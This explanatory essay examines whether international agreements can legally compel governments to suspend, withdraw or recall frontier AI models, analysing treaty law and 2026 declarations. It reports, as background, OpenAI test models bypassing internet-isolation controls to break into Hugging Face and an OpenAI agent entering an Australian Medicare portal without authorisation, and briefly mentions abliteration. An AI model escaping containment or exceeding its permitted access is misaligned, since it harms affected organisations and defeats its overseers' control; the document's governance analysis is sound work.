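# The legal force of international agreements on frontier AI incidents, shutdowns and model withdrawal

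## What stopping a frontier model means in law

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, train these models, but people almost everywhere use them. A government that wants a dangerous model stopped may therefore have no authority over the company that runs it. Governments have begun trying to solve this problem through agreements with one another. Some agreements cover warnings after a serious incident. Others, still only proposed, would have governments suspend a model or take it off the market. The legal force of such an agreement depends on international law, on each signatory's constitution, and ultimately on where the developer's computers are.

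Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made the subject a higher priority for governments. In July, models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests at the American company OpenAI bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

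The other incident happened earlier, in June, although it became public later. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, as Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

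The Medicare portal held aggregated figures on healthcare use, with no patient histories or banking details, and nobody appears to have been physically harmed in either case. Both still count as AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, including by acting outside its authorised limits. Every agreement of this kind needs a trigger, the event or finding that obliges the parties to act. A trigger that required deaths or injuries would not have covered either case.

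### Five things a government might ask for

The mildest obligation is to notify other governments, but a government can only pass on what it knows, and the developer usually knows first. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delays in one case, using emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal in the early hours of 19 June. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company then took four weeks to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for about a day and a half. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

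A treaty that only required governments to warn one another would probably have changed nothing for the first 83 days, because nothing in the public record suggests that any government had a warning to give. Domestic law would also have to require developers to report incidents, and Australia had no such law. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome one, and acknowledged that they currently decided for themselves whether to notify. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that his government would make reporting mandatory through legislation it plans to introduce in 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

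Pausing training is more demanding, and far fewer people can do it. A frontier training run occupies a large cluster of specialised chips for weeks or months. Without force, only two parties can halt it: the developer, and the company that owns the data centre, which can cut the power or the developer's access. After the July breach, OpenAI itself quarantined the weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) of the research model chiefly responsible and delayed its own frontier training runs.

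A developer may not see the need to stop a model in time. OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By OpenAI's own account, an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance, and OpenAI restarted its tests on a rebuilt system. Within days, the agents broke into Hugging Face. A foreign government with a treaty right to demand a pause would have had no way of knowing that it should use that right.

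A hosted model is one that users reach through servers its developer or a cloud company controls. Whoever runs the servers can suspend the service with little technical difficulty by refusing requests from everyone or only from users in one country. A government acting alone against a foreign operator has the cruder option of ordering local internet providers to block the service, but determined users will get around the block.

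Suspension in the wide sense is any temporary stop to a model's training, internal use or public availability. Internal use is the important part, because an agreement limited to public services would not have stopped the research model that drove the Hugging Face breach or the agent in the Medicare portal. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, and the agent was also internal and lacked the safeguards typical of public models.

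Withdrawal ends a model's availability on a market and is as much a commercial act as a technical one. The developer stops selling the model and closes accounts, and the cloud companies and app stores that distribute it drop it. Those intermediaries often have offices and staff in the country, so the regulator there can put pressure on them. But the model keeps running elsewhere, and an agent can act across a border. Even if Australia had banned the sale of every OpenAI product in May 2026, the ban would not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal in June.

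Recall also covers copies already supplied. A developer that has licensed copies to a few corporate customers knows who they are and can require them, by contract, to delete the files. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can take down the download page and a platform such as Hugging Face can remove the files, but this only stops new downloads from those places. Copies on private machines keep working without any connection to the developer, and their owners can duplicate, alter and rename them. A state can make possession a crime and prosecute the holders it finds, but nobody keeps a register of downloaded models like the vehicle registers used to recall cars.

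So no treaty can ensure the full recall of a widely downloaded model. A government that fears an open-weight model has to act before its release. This limit may soon matter, because OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach capabilities comparable to the July agents' before long.

### From the treaty to the server

A shutdown order is a government's legally binding order to suspend, withdraw or recall a model. An international agreement leads to an effective shutdown order only if four things happen:

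1. The agreement binds the state.
2. The state's own law receives the obligation.
3. Some authority in that state has the power to issue the order.
4. The order takes effect where the developer, the servers and the users are.

States bind themselves by treaty, a written agreement that they intend to be binding under international law, whatever its title. This definition follows the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that Qatar and Bahrain had made a binding agreement in the signed minutes of a meeting. Bahrain's foreign minister protested that he had never meant to conclude one, but the court relied on the text the ministers had signed. Soft law consists of declarations, commitments and standards that states adopt without intending to be legally bound. A state that ignores soft law may face diplomatic consequences, but it has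 broken no legal obligation. Calling an AI text a declaration or an agreement therefore does not by itself determine whether it is legally binding.

A treaty ordinarily binds states, not companies. If a developer's home state promises its treaty partners that it will halt dangerous training runs and then does nothing, the state has breached the treaty but the developer has not. The state cannot excuse itself by pointing to a gap in its own legislation, because the Vienna Convention bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A state can therefore be clearly in breach of a treaty even when its own courts have nothing to enforce.

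Reception is the process by which an international obligation gains force in national law. In a monist system, a treaty the state has ratified becomes part of national law without a separate statute. The Netherlands is the usual example. Its government had exempted small cafés from a smoking ban, and an association of non-smokers challenged the exemption under the World Health Organization's tobacco-control convention, which the Netherlands had joined. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court applied the convention and held that the exemption was invalid.

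In a dualist system, a treaty has no force in national courts until the legislature writes it into national law. Australia ratified the Genocide Convention in 1949, but its parliament did not make genocide a crime until 2002. In 1999, in a case brought by Aboriginal applicants, the Federal Court confirmed that genocide was not an offence under Australian law.

Monism does not make every treaty provision enforceable in court. The non-smokers won because the tobacco provision had direct effect, meaning that courts could apply it without further legislation. (American lawyers call such a provision self-executing.) The convention left the Dutch state some choice of means, but the result it required, protection from smoke in indoor public places, was clear enough for a judge to apply. A clause obliging each party to take appropriate measures against dangerous AI models would probably fail that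 test. It does not specify which models must be stopped, for how long, or on whose finding, so a Dutch judge would have as little to apply as an Australian one.

In most legal systems, an official needs a legal basis to order a private company to stop a model, usually a statute that designates the authority and defines what it may require. Laws against computer intrusion are a poor substitute because a prosecution punishes a past act, and a conviction would leave the model running. Prosecutors must also commonly prove that some person intended the act, and OpenAI maintains that the Medicare access was unintentional. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing computer intrusion laws before writing new ones, and he may be right as far as deterrence goes.

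Albanese's government is considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct. The Express Tribune reported that it has also promised an AI regulator that would oversee security controls, evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. The Australian parliament would have to decide whether to grant a power to stop a model, which differs from a power to fine its developer. This is a practical choice because the US government has already issued an order against a frontier model, Anthropic's Fable 5.

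The order must also take effect where the model is. International law separates a state's power to make rules about conduct abroad from its power to enforce them there. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which Turkey had prosecuted the French officer of the watch after a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events outside their territory, but may not exercise their power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Lawyers still argue about how wide the freedom to make rules is, and many would now require a real link between the state and the conduct. The ban on enforcement is much less controversial. For example, Australia may make it an offence for a Californian company to conceal an intrusion into an Australian government portal,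 but Australian police may not enter the company's Californian offices and seize its servers.

A developer based in California might serve its model from a data centre in Ireland to customers in Australia. The United States is then the home state, and Ireland and Australia are host states, meaning states where a model is run or used. Australia can enforce a shutdown order by fining the developer's local subsidiary, freezing assets in Australian banks and blocking the service on Australian networks. But if the developer refuses to comply, Australia needs Irish authorities to switch off the servers in Ireland and American authorities to halt a training run in Texas.

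Irish and American courts or regulators could recognise an Australian regulator's shutdown order, which means giving it legal effect in their own countries. Alternatively, a treaty could oblige Ireland and the United States to issue their own shutdown orders. Irish and American judges would then not have to enforce the Australian order, but each country would need to give the treaty effect in its domestic law and have an authority with the power to act.

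## Whether the AI agreements signed so far bind governments

Governments adopted three texts on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026: a Call for Control in September, a US–China understanding on AI incidents a few days later, and the Paris Declaration in November. They are probably not treaties, and even if a court ruled that they were, it would find no clause in which a government promises to stop a model.

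### How a court tells a treaty from a statement

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty, and the hardest part of the definition is the requirement that international law govern the agreement. The UN lawyers who drafted the article meant this requirement to cover the intention to create legal obligations. Only agreements that meet the definition are subject to Article 26, which requires the parties to perform them in good faith, and Article 27, which bars the parties from using domestic law to justify a failure to perform. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, and France never signed. International courts nevertheless treat these rules as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them.

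Courts look for that intention in the text and its setting. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), Greece tried to sue Turkey on the strength of a joint communiqué that their prime ministers had given to the press in Brussels in 1975. Nobody had signed or initialled it, but the International Court of Justice held that no rule prevents a communiqué from being a binding agreement. The Court then examined its terms and the circumstances in which it was drawn up. The prime ministers had written that the Court should resolve the dispute. But in the months before, Turkey had agreed only to talks about the terms of a joint submission, and the Court concluded that Turkey had never accepted that Greece could sue alone.

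The signed minutes in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994) passed the same test because they were more definite. The ministers had restated earlier commitments and fixed a date, May 1991, after which the parties could take their dispute to the Court. The judges concluded that the minutes listed obligations rather than just recording a discussion. The UN Charter requires treaties to be registered with the United Nations, and Bahrain objected that Qatar had waited six months to register the minutes. The Court held that the delay did not affect their validity.

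A state can also bind itself without any agreement. In 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, the French president and his ministers announced that France would end atmospheric testing after that year's tests. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, the Court held that these public statements bound France, although no other government had accepted or replied to them. A president who announced in equally clear terms that his country would halt a particular training run might bind it in the same way.

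The Court has since been more cautious. In a 1986 border case between Burkina Faso and Mali, its judges refused to treat remarks by Mali's president to a news agency as binding. They pointed out that the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one.

Governments know these cases and choose their wording accordingly. Treaties typically use "Parties" and "shall", and close with articles on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. British officials prefer "participants" and "will" when writing a non-binding text. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political settlement for Europe, 35 states went further by stating that the document could not be registered as a treaty. The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration contain no such disclaimer, so their status depends on the rest of their wording.

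### The Call for Control

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published on 21 September 2026, has 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but nobody from the United States, China, France or the United Kingdom. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit their states to a treaty without producing any special authority. Every national signatory held one of those offices, but the text they signed is not a treaty.

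The operative part contains three requests. The leaders call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory" testing before deployment. A request cannot make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to legislate. They also ask governments and regional organisations to develop common standards and strengthen transparency, including shared reporting of serious safety incidents. The signatories are partly addressing themselves here, but they did not specify which incidents a government should report, to whom, or how quickly.

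The leaders also want UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Such an institution might one day supply the trigger for a shutdown, but so far the leaders have only asked states to explore the idea.

A few sentences in the introduction use "must", for instance that AI must remain under human control, but none assigns a duty to a particular state. *Nuclear Tests* does not support treating the Call as binding either, because French leaders had announced what France itself would do, whereas the leaders in the Call described what everyone ought to do.

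### The US–China incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When they met in Washington in September, they added a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government then published its own account. The American one is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which opens with the heading "Delivering for Americans". The Chinese foreign ministry issued a one-page statement that was light on details, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Staff at ChinaTechNews.com quoted both governments' passages on AI in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026):

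| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The two countries "agreed to establish" one | The two sides agreed to establish one |

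The passages are close, but the two governments described the choice of terminology differently. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. We cannot tell from these two accounts alone whether the governments agreed on what to call the subject of their agreement. A judge would have the same difficulty if the accounts differed on a more important point.

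An agreement to establish something at least uses the language of commitment, and after *Aegean Sea* nobody can dismiss it merely because it appeared in a press document. Its content is the bigger problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to notify. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether the text defined an incident, perhaps as a stolen model or an AI-enabled intrusion, and who would sit at each end of the line. Neither government answers these questions in its passage on AI.

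The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which journalists compared the channel, had a much firmer legal basis. American and Soviet representatives signed a memorandum in June 1963 that took effect the same day. Each government undertook to keep the link working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. An annex set the telegraph cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. If either government had let the link stop working, the other could have cited a specific obligation.

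The US–China promise to exchange views on AI is weaker still, and probably does not bind either government. It appears in two separate accounts with no published signatures. Even a signed joint declaration can fail to create an obligation. In 1975 the presidents of Bolivia and Chile signed one in which they resolved to continue their dialogue. The International Court of Justice held in 2018, in a case brought by Bolivia, that it was a political document and did not oblige Chile to negotiate over Bolivia's access to the sea.

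The circumstances support the same conclusion. At the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, so they were able to announce plans for a signed document when they had them. CBS News also quoted Trump telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". That remark makes it hard to infer an American promise to suspend anything.

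Even if a court found the September promise binding, it would require the United States and China only to set up a channel. Either country could do that, leave an incident unreported for months, and still comply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that later talks could cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A duty to notify would belong in those protocols.

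The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This was Xi's view of what both countries should do. The next day Bessent went further, saying on American television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The Straits Times reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

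The American broadcaster VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The leaders did put other security matters in writing. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), a summary by a Russian state outlet, lists the declaration's points on nuclear risk, UN reform, energy and the International Criminal Court, but none on AI.

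An unwritten agreement can still bind states under customary law, although the Vienna Convention does not cover it. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in 1919. Both governments accepted that the minister had said the words, and Norway had kept its own note of them. For Shenzhen, by contrast, the public evidence is Treasury Secretary Bessent's recollection in a television interview. He was describing what two other people had agreed, on a subject outside his department, so his words are also unlikely to qualify as a binding unilateral declaration by the United States of the kind recognised in *Nuclear Tests*.

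### The Paris Declaration

The text that Emmanuel Macron's government presented on 9 November has two official titles. The Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), where the Dutch government labels it a diplomatic statement. Under Article 2, the title does not affect whether the text binds governments.

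Early accounts also disagreed about who had signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relayed a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, listed six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch ministry's list has nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also includes nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The first reports included a tenth company, Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list.

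Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, although their home country did not.

The shutdown clause applies only to developers. They promise to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including for models still in training or used only inside the company. Covering internal use is valuable because the models in both of the summer's incidents were internal. But the clause does not require developers to use these mechanisms in any particular situation, and it gives no government the right to demand a shutdown. A developer could build the mechanism, watch an agent break into a hospital network and decide to leave it running without breaking this promise.

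The words "within their control" also exclude every copy of an open-weight model that somebody else has downloaded. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs both release open-weight models, so for them the clause covers little more than the servers they run themselves. In a separate clause, developers acknowledge the risk of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They add that efforts against it should preserve the benefits of open-weight development, but they commit to no specific measure.

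The governments' own promises are milder. The signatories recognise the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They also recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and what its scope could be. A state could comply by exploring the question briefly and deciding against a mechanism. On liability, policy makers recognise a need for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they set no deadline for writing them.

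Three other clauses are firmer. One commits the signatories to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Another commits them to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This clause could matter for shutdowns if a national standard required one, but it depends entirely on national law and requires nothing where a country has no standards.

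The third is a commitment, made only by policy makers, to offer secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. It is the closest thing in the declaration to an obligation for states, because heads of government made it publicly, it is fairly specific, and a court could tell whether a government had kept it.

Even so, the Paris declaration probably does not bind the governments that signed it. They signed alongside chief executives, who cannot be parties to a treaty. The Court held in 1952 that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was a contract, not a treaty, although the British government had been involved in the negotiations. States can still make a treaty among themselves in a document that companies also sign, but they would normally separate their own obligations from the companies'. The declaration mostly uses "we" for all the signatories. It has no articles on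 ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or system of sanctions, as Libnanews noted in *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. The declaration is also unlikely to bind the governments as a set of unilateral promises under *Nuclear Tests*, since they, like Burkina Faso and Mali, could have concluded an ordinary treaty and did not.

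### The Council of Europe convention

One AI agreement, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is clearly a treaty, and its articles repeatedly use the phrase "Each Party shall". The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

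Signing the convention did not bring it into force. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and then only for those that have ratified. None did so in the first year. Until a signatory ratifies, its main legal duty is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. That duty ends if the signatory makes clear that it no longer intends to join.

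Ratification would not produce a shutdown duty either. The nearest provision, in Article 16, requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could make that assessment, decide that no ban was necessary and still comply fully. The provision is also poorly suited to a model that is dangerous whatever its customers do with it, because it concerns particular uses of AI, such as a certain kind of surveillance.

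The convention's exclusions narrow its reach much further. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. Nor does it cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal system, so the research exclusion may apply to it. A lawyer could argue that an intrusion into a public health scheme meets the exception, although the agent found only aggregated figures. That argument would be harder to make for the break-in at Hugging Face. For private companies, each party may choose either to apply the convention's principles directly or to address the risks by other appropriate measures.

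Unlike the Paris Declaration, the convention has a legally binding form, but it does not require governments to shut down an AI system. Where it says they "shall" consider a measure, they need not adopt it.

### Why governments chose soft law

Soft law on frontier AI began with the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised the risks of frontier models and resolved to work together on them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the more concrete promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. This is closer to a promise to stop than anything in the Paris Declaration, which cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

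The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, also consists of company pledges. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. It cannot be a treaty, because the United States is the only state that signed it.

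Governments have good reasons to work this way. The Paris Declaration came seven weeks after the Call for Control, and no parliament had to approve it. Companies could also sign it, which matters because they hold most of the information and run the servers. There is still no agreed definition of a serious AI incident, so a treaty written this autumn would have had to adopt an untested one, and treaties are slow to amend.

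There is also some evidence that regular contact between officials matters more at first than legal form. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* examines earlier mechanisms, such as the two countries' consultations on military safety at sea, and argues that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsement yields only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. A binding treaty would not by itself give agencies those abilities.

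The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc's report adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. An agreement can still bind governments without sanctions. Many treaties have none, and the Council of Europe convention leaves disputes between its parties to negotiation or other peaceful means. Fewer governments might also have signed a stricter declaration, since the United States did not sign even this one.

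That reply is more convincing for warnings than for shutdowns. A government that passes on a warning gives up little and can hope for one in return, so it may well cooperate without a legal duty. But if asked to halt its own leading developer, it would have to accept a large loss, perhaps on another country's evidence. CeSIA is right about shutdowns. If France asked Canada to stop a Cohere model and Canada refused, France could not accuse it of breaking the declaration.

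Soft law can turn into a treaty quickly when governments want one. The International Atomic Energy Agency issued non-binding guidelines on reporting radiation releases in January 1985. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments agreed on a binding convention on early notification by September, and it was in force by the end of October. The convention obliges a state to warn its neighbours about a release that could reach them, but not to shut down the reactor.

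## How a binding agreement to stop or withdraw a model could be written

No treaty yet obliges a government to stop an AI model, but drafters could borrow from existing agreements in other fields. Governments have agreed to report nuclear accidents, to let an international official declare a health emergency, and to phase out chemicals on a timetable that a majority of them can shorten. An AI treaty would have to specify what event triggers its obligations, who decides that the event has happened, what each government must then do and how quickly, how the stop ends, and how the parties update the technical details.

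### What researchers have proposed

Most published drafts limit model training, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. More calculation has tended to produce more capable models, and the necessary chips are expensive and traceable. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium with a cap of 10²¹ FLOP, drawing on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found other proposals with thresholds as high as 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times more.

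Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. A developer could train above the threshold if it submitted to audits of its model, information security and management. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would form an international network with authority to pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.

The strictest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft calls catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and restrict research into better training methods.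 Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly four times as much computation as the ban would allow. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal in an open letter on 13 October 2026. They want an international body to oversee containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of significant security incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. He may be right, but containment standards are a normal response to engineering failures, so his view is a better argument against a ban on training than against the letter's proposal.

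| Proposal | What sets it off | Who decides | What must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Training above 10²¹ FLOP | The parties, who review the figure at least once a year | Training above the cap |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training above a threshold, then a finding of unacceptable risk | A network of AI safety institutes | Development of that model |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or without approval above 10²² | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China | The training run, and some research |
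| Scientists' letter | Development or testing of a model capable of cyberattacks | An international body | At first, the model's access to outside networks |

The MIRI draft would leave existing models in use, on the grounds that controls on running a model would be more invasive than controls on training it. If the ban had taken effect in June 2026, OpenAI could still have run the research model that broke into Hugging Face in July. A treaty meant to cover such incidents also needs a trigger based on what a model does.

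Whether the United States and China would sign such an agreement is disputed. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that others can verify and auditors can check. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not depend on trust.

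A speaker presenting the MIRI draft in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* gave another reason for restraint, which is that a misaligned superintelligence would also kill the people who built it, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage. This argument can persuade a government to hold back only if the government believes that a misaligned superintelligence would be that dangerous.

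Chatham House, a London think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. The United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to, and China cannot accept outsiders having access to confidential model weights. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* describes the new US–China incident channel as one such measure.

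### The trigger

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies broadly. It covers accidents at both government-run and company-run nuclear facilities when radioactive material crosses or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The parties did not define that phrase, and the state where the accident happens judges first whether it applies.

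In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. No government reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied being the source. Even if it had admitted responsibility, Russia could have argued that the amounts reaching other countries were too small to require notification.

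A treaty covering "serious" AI incidents would leave the same gap, and other governments would have no network of monitoring stations to fall back on. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* points out that the Cold War hotline avoided this problem because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, deal with vagueness better. An annex gives officials four questions to ask about an outbreak:

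- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. A similar questionnaire for AI would have covered the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, which did little harm but was unexpected and crossed a border. The WHO can also ask a government to verify reports from other sources, such as doctors or the press. An AI body would need that power even more, because the first people to know about an incident usually work for the developer.

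A compute threshold avoids most arguments about definitions, since a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts. But it is a weak guide to how a particular model will behave, and Scholefield and colleagues describe it as an initial filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny. A sensible agreement would use compute to decide who needs permission to train, and a questionnaire to decide when governments must consider suspending an existing model. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recommends a similar combination, with agreed capability thresholds for testing and mandatory reporting of incidents across borders.

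### Who decides

Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General can declare an international emergency after consulting the affected government and a committee of experts, even if either objects. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one for mpox in July 2022, although nine committee members were against it and six were in favour. An official with the same power to declare AI emergencies could act within hours.

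Governments accept this arrangement largely because a declaration requires little of them. The regulations define the Director-General's accompanying recommendations as non-binding advice. On 30 January 2020, Tedros declared an emergency over the new coronavirus and the WHO recommended no travel restrictions. The next day, the United States announced that it would refuse entry to most foreigners who had recently been in China. A finding that obliged the American government to shut down OpenAI's best model would require much more, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to leave such a decision to one official.

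The MIRI draft would leave the decision to the two governments. It aims to give as few parties as possible a say over changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. But on a council of two, neither member can outvote the other, so each could block a finding against its own developers.

Scholefield and colleagues would instead rely on experts, though these would work for governments. Some tests require access to a model's weights, which a developer's home state may reserve for its own institute, so the institutes would probably have to accept one another's results. The Trump administration blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models until 11 October 2026. Under the conditional treaty, a similar block could prevent foreign testers from finding a risk unacceptable.

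The treaty must also settle who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe two opposing views. Miotti and Wasil want developers to produce evidence that a model is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and suggests tests that would convince sceptics, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts create a biological weapon.

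Who bears the burden of proof would decide many cases, because tests are often inconclusive. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. After an inconclusive test, the model would have to be stopped if the burden is on the developer, but could keep running if it is on the government. It would be reasonable to accept weak evidence for a suspension of a few days and to require much stronger evidence for a withdrawal, which could ruin a company.

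### What each government must do, and by when

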